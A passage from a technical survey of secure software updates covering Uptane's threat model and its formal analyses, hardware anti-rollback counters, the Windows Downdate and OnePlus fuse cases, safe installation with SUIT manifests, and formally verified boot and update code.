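The standard assumes that an attacker may control one repository but not both, and a primary or a secondary but not both in the same car. It also assumes that attackers can intercept and alter messages inside the vehicle. The case in the second row of the table is therefore within its threat model, yet partial verification gives no protection in that case. A carmaker that wants protection against a hacked Director has to use full verification on every ECU that could endanger someone.

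### What the standard leaves out

Both repositories can approve the same malicious image. If an intruder on the brake supplier's build server adds malware to an image before the supplier signs it, the carmaker will publish the infected image and the Director will instruct vehicles to install it. Every ECU will accept the image because the hashes match. Matching hashes show only that both repositories approved the same file, even if no one examined it.

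The standard excludes malware inside a trusted package and any compromise of the systems that store, build or package the software, though it mentions Scudo, an optional addition that deals with the supply chain. It also excludes physical tampering with ECUs outside the vehicle and problems with the diagnostic connections that workshops use to reprogram ECUs directly. An attacker who can install software through the diagnostic port doesn't need to defeat Uptane's checks, so the carmaker has to secure the port separately.

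### Formal analyses and criticisms

Kuppusamy and colleagues, who designed Uptane, were the first to point out that it could allow rollback. They warned in 2016 that an attacker who compromised the Director could instruct vehicles to install an obsolete image if the carmaker still listed it as approved. To prevent this, they forbade downgrades by default. The current standard uses a release counter, which remains optional.

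The most thorough analysis of Uptane is *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024), which examined version 2.1. It defines eight security properties, one of which is that an ECU never accepts an image older than the previous one. It checks each property in nine situations, ranging from no attacker to an attacker with every repository key, for a total of 72 combinations. It uses one program, Tamarin, to work out which messages each attacker could forge or replay, and then another, Kind 2, to search for a sequence of events that would violate the property. The search reached an answer in 69 of the 72 cases.

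Lorch and colleagues found eleven attacks and counted six as new. Three of those six were known attacks that needed a weaker attacker than earlier work had assumed. The study focused on secondaries that perform only partial verification, so most of its results offer little evidence about full verification.

One of the new attacks is a freeze that requires no keys. The attacker blocks the messages that carry the current time and keeps replaying an old list. If the ECU keeps using the last time it received, the list never expires. The standard doesn't require an ECU to stop when the time is missing, and the deployment guidance contains conflicting instructions for the primary to continue without an updated time and for all ECUs to skip to the end and report an error. The project had an open issue about this in 2024 and has not released a new version of the standard since. Implementers should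 make the ECU stop and report the error. This gives the attacker little extra power, because anyone who can block time messages can usually block updates as well.

Two other attacks give the Director outdated information about a vehicle. In the first, an attacker intercepts the vehicle's manifest and delivers it much later. The Director rejects any manifest whose number it has already received, but this number is new to it, so it accepts the manifest and chooses updates for software the car may no longer run. In the second, an attacker inside the car intercepts and delays a single ECU's report, which the primary then includes in a new manifest. Lorch and colleagues state that version 2.1 addressed both attacks. Checking the time in each report would expose an old one, but Uptane's *Changelog* (2023) records that version 2.1.0 changed this check from a requirement to a recommendation. A Director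 can therefore omit the check and remain vulnerable while still conforming to the standard.

Lorch and colleagues also found a rollback attack that requires no keys, but it works only if the carmaker omits two optional protections. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that a repository raise a metadata file's version number whenever it changes the file, and that each image have a release counter. If both are missing, an attacker can block the time messages and replay an old list that has the same version number as the current one. The ECU then installs the older image named in that list. Version 2.1.0 of the standard still leaves both protections optional, so a carmaker should write them into its own requirements.

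In the most serious finding, an attacker with the Director's keys and access to the car's internal network can install malware, old images or images for the wrong hardware on a partial-verification ECU without taking over the primary. The deployment guidance for version 2.1.0 cites the malware risk as a reason to prefer full verification, but the project has not removed the weakness.

Lorch and colleagues proved that, in their model, an attacker inside the car with no keys cannot install malware, even on a partial-verification ECU. They found no rollback by such an attacker when the carmaker uses the optional protections, but the search ran out of time before it could rule one out. Their model had one primary and two secondaries and left out delegations. They did not test the attacks on real software.

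Earlier formal work was narrower. According to Lorch and colleagues, Ioana Boureanu's 2023 analysis of version 2.0 also used Tamarin, with five kinds of attacker and seven properties. Some proofs took more than 20 hours on powerful servers, and others never finished. Two of the properties, confidentiality and resistance to blocked updates, failed trivially. Other teams modelled Uptane using attack trees and a formal language for communicating processes, but considered only attacks that its designers had already listed.

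In *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard*, Visalom, Antoci and colleagues (2025) reviewed version 2.1.0 of the standard. They found it unclear whether the release counter check requires an ECU to compare old and new counters from the Director alone or from both repositories, but concluded that another part of the standard resolves the ambiguity. Their study contains no attack tests, and they left a penetration test for a later paper.

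### Current version and use

In June 2026, the latest version on Uptane's list of releases was still 2.1.0, dated 6 June 2023. The changelog describes it as a minor release consisting mostly of clarifications.

It is difficult to tell how many cars use Uptane, or how much of it they use. The project publishes a standard but no official software. Its guidance lists two companies that sell Uptane products, HERE Technologies and Airbiquity, and several open-source projects that implement "all or part" of the standard. Lorch and colleagues list Renault, Infiniti, Bosch and Continental among the clients of commercial platforms that support Uptane. They also report that developers were adding Uptane to Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system used by Toyota, Ford, Mercedes and others. Neither fact shows that any of these companies' cars perform full verification.

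The Automotive Grade Linux version of Uptane omitted parts of metadata verification, and in 2024 Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, free implementation. The Uptane project has marked its reference implementation as obsolete. In 2025 Visalom and colleagues considered OTA Community Edition the best available implementation, but saw a lack of open-source alternatives. Anyone assessing a product that claims to use Uptane should therefore ask which ECUs perform full verification, whether release counters are mandatory, and what an ECU does when it cannot get the time.

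## Refusing old versions with hardware counters

The rollback checks in TUF and Uptane fail if an attacker can restore a device's storage to an earlier state. An anti-rollback counter is a number that can only increase. The device keeps it where ordinary software cannot lower it, and refuses any software whose version is lower than the counter.

### Why a number on the disk fails

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a password and saves the count to disk before it checks each guess. An attacker can copy the disk, make some guesses, crash the machine, restore the copy and start again with the old count, as many times as they like.

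Encryption and hashes don't prevent a rollback, because the attacker doesn't need to read or change any of the data. An old copy of the whole disk contains old data and the old hashes that match it. A running program could compare the disk with hashes in memory, but a crash clears the memory. After the restart, the restored disk looks like one that has survived an ordinary power cut.

The same trick works on the door lock. An attacker who restores a March copy of its storage brings back both the vulnerable release 7 and March's record of the newest metadata, so the lock's TUF client detects nothing wrong. The attacker may not need to open the case. The Android Open Source Project warns that, however secure the update process is, an intruder who briefly controls a phone's operating system can write an older, less secure version to its storage and restart into it.

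### The counter rule

The maker puts a security version, v, inside the signed part of each software image. The device stores a minimum version, s, and accepts an image only if the signature is valid and v ≥ s. After accepting an image with a higher v, the device can raise s to match, but it never lowers s.

The device has to make this check every time it starts, because an attacker who writes directly to storage bypasses the installer. The check is usually made by the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, after code in read-only memory has checked the boot loader.

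The security version is separate from the release number and should rise only when a release fixes a security flaw:

| Release of the lock's software | Change | Security version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Still has the flaw in the PIN check | 3 |
| 8 | Fixes the PIN check | 4 |
| 9 | Adds radio features | 4 |
| 10 | Unlocks faster | 4 |

A lock with a stored minimum of 4 refuses release 7. But if release 10 drains the battery, the maker can send the lock back to release 8 or 9. If the number rose with every release, as Uptane's release counter does, the maker could not send the lock back to any earlier release.

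Someone has to recognise each fix as a security fix. If release 9 also removed a flaw that nobody had noticed, the lock would still accept release 8 until the maker found out and published a release with security version 5. The rule also relies on the signer to number images correctly. A thief with the signing key can label release 7 as security version 4, or even 5, and the lock will accept it.

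The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* documents how phones apply this rule, using the term "rollback index" for the security version. An image can have several indexes, one for each separately signed part, and the phone rejects the image if any of them is too low. If the maker doesn't set the index, it defaults to zero, and the check runs at every start but never rejects an image. Testers should therefore try to start a genuine old image and confirm that the phone rejects it.

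### Where to keep the counter

| Place | Who can raise it | Who can lower it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time fuses | Boot code, if it locks the fuses before starting anything else | Nobody, short of replacing the chip | A fixed number of increments |
| Replay-protected flash | Secure software that shares a key with the flash chip | The same software, if an attacker takes it over | Only as safe as that software and key |
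| TPM counter | Any program with the authorisation set for that counter | Nobody, through the chip's commands | Other code has to read it and act on it |
| A quorum of other machines | The protected program on the main machine | An attacker who defeats enough of the machines | Needs a network, and the other machines |

**Fuses** are links in a chip that a current can permanently change, or "blow". The device counts the blown fuses, so three blown fuses mean version 3. It can't use them to store an ordinary binary number, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two blown fuses. A bank of 32 fuses therefore allows 32 increments. At four increments a year, the bank lasts eight years.

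At that rate, the door lock would need 60 fuses to last its fifteen years. With 32, the maker can increment the counter about twice a year. If the chip uses two fuses for each increment in case one fails, 32 fuses allow only 16 increments, which would last four years at four a year. Once the fuses run out, the lock can still install updates, but it can no longer refuse the versions those updates replace.

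A maker can save fuses by combining several fixes into one increment. It can also use fuses only for the boot loader, which then checks everything else against a version number in rewritable memory. Four increments a year is probably more than a boot loader needs. Google warned Pixel 6 owners about one increment in August 2022 and another in May 2025.

Malicious software that can blow fuses can carry out a fast-forward attack by setting the minimum version above that of every image the maker has signed, though it can't bring back an old version. A new root file can't repair the damage.

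**Replay-protected flash** is a small area of a device's ordinary flash chip. The chip shares a secret key with a secure environment on the processor. Each write includes a code computed with that key and the chip's current count of writes, so an attacker can't record a write and send it again. Each read request includes a new random number that the chip must return, so an attacker can't reuse an old reply. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes how U-Boot, an open-source boot loader, can store Android's rollback indexes in this area through OP-TEE, a small secure operating system. The chip can count about four billion writes, so running out isn't a concern. But the memory is rewritable, and only OP-TEE's code prevents the rollback indexes from being lowered.

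A TPM is a security chip found in most PCs. It has counters that a program can increase but not decrease. In TPM 2.0, deleting a counter doesn't get around this because a new one starts no lower than the highest value a deleted one had reached. Constant writing wears out the chip's memory, but a few software updates a year won't cause this. The main weakness is that the TPM only stores the number, so an attacker who replaces the boot loader that reads it can bypass the check.

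Designers should consider how often a number changes before they store it in a hardware counter. Storing the version number of a TUF timestamp file that the maker re-signs every hour would use up 32 fuses in 32 hours. The security version belongs in fuses, and metadata versions belong in replay-protected flash if the device has any.

### Asking other machines

Rollback is harder to prevent on cloud servers. A customer can rent a virtual machine whose memory the processor shields even from the cloud provider, but the provider still controls the disk. Chu and colleagues doubt that such machines have even a small amount of trusted storage for a counter, so their system, Rollbaccine, relies instead on copies of the data held by other protected machines.

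It works beneath the file system, so applications need no changes:

1. The main machine encrypts each block of data before writing it to disk, keeps a hash of it in protected memory and gives the write a number.
2. It sends the same write to one or more backup machines.
3. If the application has asked for a guarantee that the data will survive a crash, the main machine waits until the backups confirm that they have received this write and all earlier ones. Other writes go to the backups in the background.
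4. After a crash, the machine finds the most up-to-date survivor, fetches its hashes, scans its own disk and replaces every block that doesn't match.

Rollbaccine needs at least f + 1 machines to recover from f failures, so the standard setup has one main machine and one backup. If an attacker rolls back both, Rollbaccine detects the rollback but can't repair the data, so it refuses to run. The attack causes an outage, but the application doesn't use old data. During recovery, a separate service records which machines are current, because an attacker could otherwise start a second, stale copy and send some users to it.

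Chu and colleagues measured the slowdown on Microsoft's Azure cloud, comparing each workload's performance with its performance on an unprotected local disk. The PostgreSQL database lost 15% of its throughput, and its response time rose by 19%. A distributed file system lost at most 5%. A simulated mail server that forces data to disk every four operations slowed much more, with throughput falling by 71% and response time rising to 2.7 times the original.

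Rollbaccine was also 208 times faster than Nimble, an earlier system, at file operations that change data. For that comparison, Nimble was set to protect every write individually. Nimble's designers had grouped 100 writes together, which is faster but leaves the most recent ones open to rollback. Adapting the same file system to Nimble had taken three person-months.

Recovery is slow. With a 600 GB disk, fetching the hashes took 11 seconds and checking the disk took about 395 seconds. The machine also took one to eleven minutes to start.

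Rollbaccine is more complex than software updates require. A security version changes a few times a year, so a small replicated service that stored one number for each server would be enough. Rollbaccine's backups also copy whatever the machine's own software writes, including an old release installed by an intruder inside the machine, so the machine still needs a version check. A device such as a door lock can't rely on these backups either, because it must be able to start without waiting for a network connection.

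### When to raise the counter

If a device raises its counter before confirming that the new version works, it can end up with no version it is allowed to run. If it waits too long, attackers can keep exploiting the flaw in the old version. The timing matters most on devices with two slots, each holding a complete copy of the software. These devices install an update in the unused slot and return to the other if the update doesn't work.

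Suppose the lock runs release 7, with security version 3, from slot A, and its stored minimum security version is 3. It then installs release 8, with security version 4, in slot B.

A lock that raises its minimum security version to 4 when it first starts release 8 risks being left with no image it can boot. If release 8 crashes, the boot loader tries the image in slot A but rejects it because its security version is 3. Someone then has to visit the lock with a cable and a newer image.

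The Android Open Source Project recommends raising the stored index only from a slot that the device has already marked as successful. The minimum therefore stays at 3 when the lock first starts release 8, and if release 8 crashes, the lock safely falls back to release 7. If release 8 works, the lock marks slot B as successful, and the next restart raises the minimum to 4.

For systems that let users return to an earlier version at will, it recommends storing the highest values that still allow every bootable slot to start. If one slot's indexes are 42 and 101 and the other's are 43 and 103, the device stores 42 and 101. To find these values, the device has to verify both slots at every start, which can slow startup.

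| | Raise at the first start of release 8 | Raise at the first restart after release 8 succeeds | Raise when both slots would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 8 crashes on its first start | Neither slot may run | The lock returns to release 7 | The lock returns to release 7 |
| Slot B fails a month and several restarts later | Neither slot may run | Neither slot may run | The lock returns to release 7 |
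| An attacker can restore release 7 | Until the first start | Until that restart | Until a later update replaces release 7 in slot A |

The delay in the middle column can last for months. A door lock may run that long without restarting, and its minimum stays at 3 the whole time, so the maker should schedule a restart soon after the update succeeds. The operating system normally sets the success mark, so an intruder who already controls release 8 could withhold the mark and keep release 7 acceptable indefinitely.

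It is safer for the lock to confirm that release 8 works, copy it to slot A as well, and only then raise the minimum. This still closes the old flaw within days and keeps both slots usable. The lock can no longer fall back to release 7, but the higher minimum would have ruled that out anyway.

Google's phones don't make the extra copy. The May 2026 update for the Pixel 10 raised the boot loader's anti-rollback version, and Google warned that owners who installed it could not go back to older Android 16 builds, as Droid Life (2026) reported. The update left the old boot loader in the other slot. According to Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices*, if an owner then installs a build that fails to start, the phone falls back to that slot, can't run the old boot loader and becomes unbootable. Owners can avoid this by installing the full update a second time, so that both slots have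 the new boot loader.

9to5Google (2022) had already described this problem when Android 13 came out, and Google gave a similar warning for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 in May 2025. It mostly affects people who install builds by hand. But a maker that has to give the same special instructions three times would do better to have the phone update both slots itself.

### Windows Downdate

Windows system files were signed, but some of the most sensitive parts of the system had no minimum version. In *Windows Downdate* (August 2024), SafeBreach researcher Alon Leviev showed how to make the Windows update process install old versions of system components on a fully patched machine, which brought back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Windows then reported that it was up to date but could not install later updates, and its repair tools found nothing wrong.

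The main target was virtualization-based security. This Windows feature keeps passwords and security checks in an isolated layer, which should stay safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the system. Leviev downgraded three parts of it, including the hypervisor that enforces the isolation, and found that none had protection against downgrades. Since Microsoft announced the feature in 2015, its design had let less privileged layers update files belonging to more privileged ones.

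Microsoft rated the flaw as medium severity because the attack requires administrator rights, but the isolated layer exists to withstand an attacker who already has those rights. The less trusted part of the system was choosing which version of the more trusted part would run, a mistake that anyone building a trusted core should avoid.

Microsoft had known of the findings since February 2024. Its first remedy, published that August, was an optional policy that blocks outdated files. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) explains that the PC records the policy in its firmware. If someone later removes the policy or substitutes an older one, Windows doesn't start and shows no error message, and the PC may restart in a loop. The owner then has to turn off Secure Boot, the firmware's check on what may start, because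 reformatting the disk doesn't help. Recovery drives also stop working unless the owner updates them beforehand.

In April 2025 Microsoft added a milder policy that is on by default. It blocks old files each time Windows runs but isn't recorded in the firmware, so the PC still starts if the user uninstalls an update. By July 2025 Microsoft had extended protection to all supported versions of Windows, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-21302* (2024).

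Some newer systems, including Windows 11 version 24H2, also tie the isolated layer's encryption keys to the policy version. If an attacker rolls back both the policy and the files, the old software may run but can't unlock the protected data. Users who haven't applied the stricter policy can still go back one update without losing access. This is a useful alternative to refusing to start and protects secrets well, but it would do little for a door lock or a safety layer, where running the old software is itself dangerous.

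Another flaw, in Windows Update, let an attacker with ordinary user rights reintroduce old vulnerabilities if a privileged user unwittingly helped. Microsoft released a fix on 8 October 2024, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-38202* (2024). But later that month SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024) reported that an administrator could still take over the update process. Microsoft had left this unpatched because it doesn't consider an administrator gaining access to the kernel to be crossing a security boundary.

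The Windows boot manager, which starts the operating system, has had an anti-rollback number since July 2024. In 2023, the BlackLotus malware had replaced the boot manager with an older, vulnerable version. Microsoft first blocked vulnerable boot managers one by one, then decided it was more reliable to stop trusting the certificate that had signed all the old ones. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the anti-rollback number, which supplements this revocation. The boot manager compares its own number with one in the firmware and refuses to run if its own is lower. Microsoft raises the number only when it fixes a significant security issue.

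Storing that number in the firmware is still optional. Microsoft lists HP machines, Qualcomm-based devices and VMware virtual machines among the systems with compatibility problems, and has set no date for making the related certificate ban mandatory. It evidently considers unbootable PCs a more immediate danger than downgrade attacks.

### OnePlus blows a fuse

OnePlus, a Chinese phone maker, introduced fuse-based protection in January 2026 with little notice. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported that certain updates to ColorOS, the version of Android on its Chinese phones, blew a fuse when installed. The affected models included the OnePlus 13 and 15. Installing older software afterwards could leave the phone permanently unusable, and the only repair was a new motherboard. OnePlus had also reportedly withdrawn its official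 downgrade packages for the OnePlus 13.

Many OnePlus owners install custom versions of Android. DroidWin, a how-to site, warned that almost all the custom versions available for the OnePlus 13 predated the change and would immediately disable an updated phone. The usual repair tools could not fix the phone because they work in software.

A week later OnePlus said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to improve security and would restore them in its next routine update. Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026) found that the statement also covered phones sold outside China. Owners of disabled phones had to contact customer support. One unconfirmed explanation was that OnePlus was closing a flaw that let thieves wipe and resell stolen phones.

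A blown fuse is permanent, and OnePlus did not explain how it would make downgrades possible again. It could rebuild older releases with a higher security version, which the phones would accept. If those builds also included the security fix, owners would get their old features back without the flaw. OnePlus could have prepared these builds before it blew the first fuse.

### The dispute over irreversibility

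For some customers, the damage went beyond the disabled phones. Android Authority's *I’ve been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026) called the update a breaking point. People who object to irreversible counters usually worry about bad releases, repairs or the owner's right to choose what runs on a device.

Bad releases are the easiest of these to deal with. Most releases don't change the security version, so the maker can withdraw them freely. The difficult case is a release that fixes a security flaw but breaks something else. Suppose release 8 repairs the PIN check but jams the lock's motor on cold days, and the maker discovers this after the minimum has risen to 4. The maker then has to add the PIN fix to release 7 and sign the result as a new release with security version 4. That could take days, with customers locked out in the meantime. Waiting a few weeks before raising the minimum would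 make this less likely, but attackers could use the PIN flaw during those weeks. The maker has to weigh the two risks, and the wait should be shorter if attackers are already using the flaw.

Repairs fail when the only available image is too old. Microsoft warns of this problem with recovery drives, and a workshop that keeps old images for old devices will run into it too. The maker can prevent most of these failures by publishing a recovery image with the new security version, and testing it on every model, before any device raises its counter. But if the maker goes out of business, those devices can run only its last release and any earlier ones with the same security version.

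Android lets owners turn off the version check by unlocking the phone, which they must confirm on the device itself. The phone then erases all user data, sets its stored indexes to zero and stops enforcing the check. It displays a warning for at least ten seconds at every start. Someone attacking over the internet can't confirm the unlock, and a thief who does so can't get the erased data. This works only for counters in rewritable storage, so owners don't have the option if the phone's maker uses fuses instead.

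Erasing the data is a good safeguard for a phone because the data is what a thief most wants. A door lock has little data worth stealing, so a burglar would willingly erase it to bring back the faulty PIN check. The lock's reset button should therefore be on the inside of the door. Likewise, people may keep a way to reset a trusted core's counter, but the improver must not be able to reset or raise it. Raising the counter would block a return to the old core even if the new one were harmful.

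## Installing an update with verified code

A version check at startup keeps an old release from running, but it doesn't install the new one, and neither does The Update Framework (TUF). TUF's specification excludes defining package formats and performing the update. The client verifies the downloaded file and copies it to the location the application specifies. The application "can do with it whatever it wishes", so a faulty installer can still undo the protection the signatures provided.

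The door lock's installer reads the update's instructions, writes the new software to the unused slot and checks what it wrote. It then sets the lock to start from that slot and restarts it. If the new software passes a test, the lock keeps it. Otherwise, the lock goes back to the old software. Each step has a typical failure.

### Reading the instructions

The instructions usually come in a file called a manifest. The Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, has designed a manifest format for small devices. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* shows the June 2026 draft waiting for publication, held up by a missing reference. The group published its general architecture for firmware updates in 2021.

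The draft *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes the SUIT manifest, a short program that a small interpreter on the device runs. Some commands test a condition, such as whether the device is the right model, and others fetch, copy, swap or run software.

The usual fault at this step is a bug in the parser, the code that turns the file's bytes into usable data. A malformed file can crash a buggy parser or make it overwrite other memory. SUIT therefore requires the device to verify the manifest's signature before parsing any section, which prevents attackers without a signing key from exploiting these bugs.

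But some code must still read unverified data to find the signature, and a bug in such code caused the go-tuf crash described earlier. SUIT keeps this code simple by putting the signatures ahead of the manifest and wrapping each part in a string of known length, so the device can hash the manifest without interpreting it. A verified parser would be a good choice for the parsing that remains. Microsoft Research's EverParse, for example, generates C parsers from a description of the format, with a machine-checked proof that they never read outside their input.

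SUIT lets a device keep a list of what each signer may do, so that even a validly signed manifest from the radio supplier can't overwrite the lock's main program.

### Writing to the right place

The lock's installer only has to pick the unused slot. On a computer with ordinary files, the installer has to choose a path for each file, and it shouldn't trust a path supplied by the update.

Sigstore's older TUF client saved each target file under a path it built by joining its cache directory to the file's name in the signed metadata. NIST's *CVE-2026-24137 Detail* explains that the client never checked whether the resulting path was still inside that directory. If the cache is at "/var/cache/tuf", a file named "../../../usr/bin/updater" is saved at "/usr/bin/updater", because each ".." moves up one level. A malicious repository could therefore overwrite any file that the client had permission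 to change.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-24137* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.8 out of 10. Sigstore's public service was unaffected because a quorum of trusted people validates its metadata. People who used the old client with a less trustworthy repository were at risk. Version 1.10.4 fixed the flaw.

A signature doesn't make a file name safe, since it only proves who chose the name. Delegation makes this worse, because a supplier whose authority covers names beginning with "radio/" could sign a file called "radio/../boot/loader", and a client that compared only the start of the name would accept it. An installer should work out the final path, following any links, and refuse anything outside the intended directory. A device with fixed slots can avoid the problem by ignoring names and choosing the slot itself.

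### Checking the bytes that will run

TUF checks the file that the client downloaded, which may not be what the device later runs. If the device checks an image in memory and then copies it to flash, an attacker who can change the image between those two steps can get unapproved software installed even though the check passed. The device should instead check the copy in flash after the last write, while nothing else can write there. With SUIT manifests, the device checks the image at the end of installation and again before each start.

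Patches also need this second check. To save bandwidth, the maker may send only the differences between two releases. TUF's hash then covers the patch, not the resulting software, and a genuine patch produces broken software if the device applies it to the wrong release. SUIT requires an update to end either in an error or in a correct state that the device can check against known hashes.

The correct state of a Linux machine is harder to define, because packages contain scripts that change the system's settings during installation. On some organisations' machines, the kernel records a hash of each program before loading it and a monitoring system compares these hashes with an approved list, so every update looks like an attack. Signing each file helps with new programs but not with settings that a script has altered.

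*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) puts a proxy between the machines and the package repository. The proxy rewrites unsafe scripts so that their results are predictable, adds signatures that the monitor can check, and re-signs the package. It could handle 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories, and the repository grew by 3.6%. The proxy also compares several mirrors, so it can find the current version of a package if attackers control only a minority of them. The comparison took up to 2.2 seconds with mirrors on three continents.

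The drawback is a new signing key that can authorise any package. Ozga and colleagues keep it in an isolated part of an Intel processor, where the machine's administrator can't read it, but their threat model excludes attacks that extract secrets by observing the processor's behaviour. Designers of a new system would do better to ban installation scripts and ship complete images, because the maker can sign an image's final state in advance.

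### Surviving a power cut

The lock switches to the new release by changing a stored value that determines which slot to start from. If the switch requires changing several values and the power fails partway through, the lock may start with a mixture of old and new values.

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, solve this for some of the smallest chips in use, which have only a few kilobytes of memory. The running software downloads the new release to a free area of flash. Code in read-only memory (ROM) then checks that its version number is higher and that it comes with a valid code computed from a secret key, which the chip shares with the sender. If both checks pass, the ROM code makes three changes:

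1. It points the chip at the new software.
2. It replaces the table that lists which routine handles each hardware interrupt.
3. It computes an acknowledgement for the sender.

If the update stopped after the first change, the new software would run with the old interrupt routines, which may contain the flaw that the update fixes. The ROM code therefore sets a flag in flash before making the changes and clears it after finishing them. After every restart, the ROM code runs first and checks the flag.

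| When the power fails | Flag on restart | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| During the download or the checks | Clear | Runs the old software, and the sender tries again |
| During the three changes | Set | Repeats all three |
| After the three changes | Clear | Runs the new software |

Repeating the changes is harmless because each one writes the same values as before. The checks and the changes run without interruption. If another part of the chip tries to access memory directly while they run, the chip resets, so nobody can alter the new software after the ROM code has checked it.

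SUIT requires every device to be able to resume or repeat an interrupted update, but doesn't specify how. A device can keep a recovery image, use a manifest that skips completed steps, or record its progress in a journal. Commands that destroy their own input, such as swapping two images, need special care because the device can't simply run them again.

### The first start

A release can have a valid signature and still crash, so the lock should start it on trial with a watchdog running. This is a hardware timer that restarts the device if its software stops responding. During the trial, the lock can check that the motor turns, that a wrong PIN fails and that the radio connects. It should also check that it can still fetch and verify an update, because otherwise the maker can't repair anything else remotely. The lock commits to the new release only after these checks pass, and raises its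 anti-rollback minimum later.

CASU has no such trial. Once the chip has switched, the old software is no longer authorised, and the new software has to include the routine that downloads the next update. If that routine is broken, no acknowledgement arrives, so the sender knows something went wrong but can't send a fix over the network.

Under SUIT, a device whose newest software crashes or stops responding may fall back to the next newest, if its policy allows. An attacker who can cut the power every time the device tries the newest software could use this to keep the device on a vulnerable release. For software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for security-critical code, Moran and colleagues say that a device may have to require a new installation rather than fall back.

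The trial mainly protects against accidents. If the new software judges its own test, a malicious release can simply report success.

### What a proof covers

An installer is formally verified if a computer has checked a mathematical proof that its code meets a written specification. Testing covers the cases that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every case that the specification describes. A useful specification for the lock would be:

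*For every state s that the lock can reach, including after a power cut at any instruction, the slot it would start from in state s holds a complete image that passed the signature and version checks.*

A proof that update code is correct depends on assumptions. It might assume that flash memory keeps what the code writes, that the compiler translates the code correctly and that nobody can forge signatures. If any of these assumptions is false, the code can fail even though the proof contains no mistake.

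None of the systems below has a proof of that whole specification. In CASU, the proof covers a small circuit that watches the processor. Let PC be the address of the instruction that the processor is running. The circuit guarantees two rules:

- (something writes to protected memory) ∧ (PC ∉ ROM code) → reset
- (PC ∉ installed software) ∧ (PC ∉ ROM code) → reset

Protected memory holds the installed software, the pointer to it, the flag and the interrupt table. Under the first rule, only the ROM code can change what is installed. Under the second, only the installed software and the ROM code can run, so code an attacker injects elsewhere in memory cannot.

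De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues verified these rules with a model checker, a program that tests whether any state a system can reach breaks a rule. Their circuit added 95 lines of hardware description to 481 lines from an earlier verified design, and the check took less than a second.

The installer is about 140 lines of C in ROM. The cryptographic code it calls has such a proof, but the installer does not. Both rules allow the ROM code to write anything, so if the installer compared two version numbers the wrong way round, the circuit would protect an outdated release. People can review 140 lines closely, but the most important decision depends on them. The design also does not cover physical attacks, including reprogramming the chip over a cable.

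### Amazon's boot code

The largest deployment is at Amazon. Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020), in *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, proved that the first code to run on the company's servers is memory-safe, meaning it never reads or writes outside the memory it should use. This code runs before the usual defences against memory errors are available. Its main input is configuration data stored in fuses and registers, which a supplier's mistake or a faulty patch can leave in an unexpected state.

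The team used CBMC, a tool that looks for any input that would make a C program break a rule. It handles loops by writing out every repetition, which is practical here because boot code mostly loops over arrays of known size. Hardware was more difficult to handle because boot code communicates with devices by reading and writing particular memory addresses, and the value at such an address can change without the program writing to it. The team could model a device as returning any value, which never hides an error but can cause false alarms. Where that caused too many, they could write a more precise model of the device. They also had to extend CBMC to read the separate file that sets the program's memory layout.

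To run faster, the analysis uses a simplified model in place of the boot code's own routines for copying and filling memory. It therefore covers how the boot code uses those routines but not the code inside them.

According to the entry for *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers* in Britain's 2021 research assessment, the code runs on more than 300,000 servers, and the proof shows that an attacker can't force them to start in a modified state. The second claim is too strong. Memory safety removes one important way of doing this, but a memory-safe program can still fail to check a signature.

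According to AWS's security blog, Amazon reruns the verification every time developers change the code. This routine may be Amazon's most useful contribution for other implementers, because a proof of an earlier version gives little assurance about the current one.

### The code around the proof

Even a fully verified program depends on unverified parts. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes verified firmware for the Ledger Flex, a device that signs transactions. The proof covers a model of the application's logic. The paper lists the parts that users must trust without proof, including two compilers, the virtual machine that runs the code, and the routines that connect it to the hardware. It leaves proofs for one of the compilers and the virtual machine to future work. A similar list would help anyone judging an installer described as "verified".

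The case for verification is still strong, because small checking programs contain more mistakes than their size suggests. One framework for the Linux kernel uses such a program to check proofs that code is safe to run. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in this checker while writing a formal description of it. Some were memory errors, and others made the checker silently skip steps of the proof. The researchers showed that forged proofs could make the kernel accept arbitrary unsafe programs.

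The verified replacement comes with a proof that its reasoning is sound and another that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. An installer needs both guarantees because a malicious file can also block updates by making the installer run forever.

### Proving to the sender that it worked

TUF has no way for a device to prove that it installed an update. Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018), in *ASSURED*, add one for small devices managed by a local controller, such as a hub that looks after all the locks in a building:

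1. The maker signs a short token containing the software's hash and size and any conditions, such as the device model. It then publishes the token and the software through TUF.
2. The hub downloads them and performs all of TUF's checks.
3. The hub decides whether to install the update now and sends it to the lock over an authenticated connection.
4. The lock checks the maker's signature and the conditions, and installs the software.
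5. Isolated code on the lock measures the installed software and sends the hub an authenticated result.

If the result is wrong or never arrives, the hub treats the update as failed. Malware in the lock's ordinary software can't forge a good result, because it has no access to the key.

Uptane's ECUs also sign reports about their software. But Asokan and colleagues object that Uptane assumes the device is secure. If malware controls the code that writes the report, it can put anything in the report. ASSURED therefore requires hardware or a secure operating system kernel to isolate that code.

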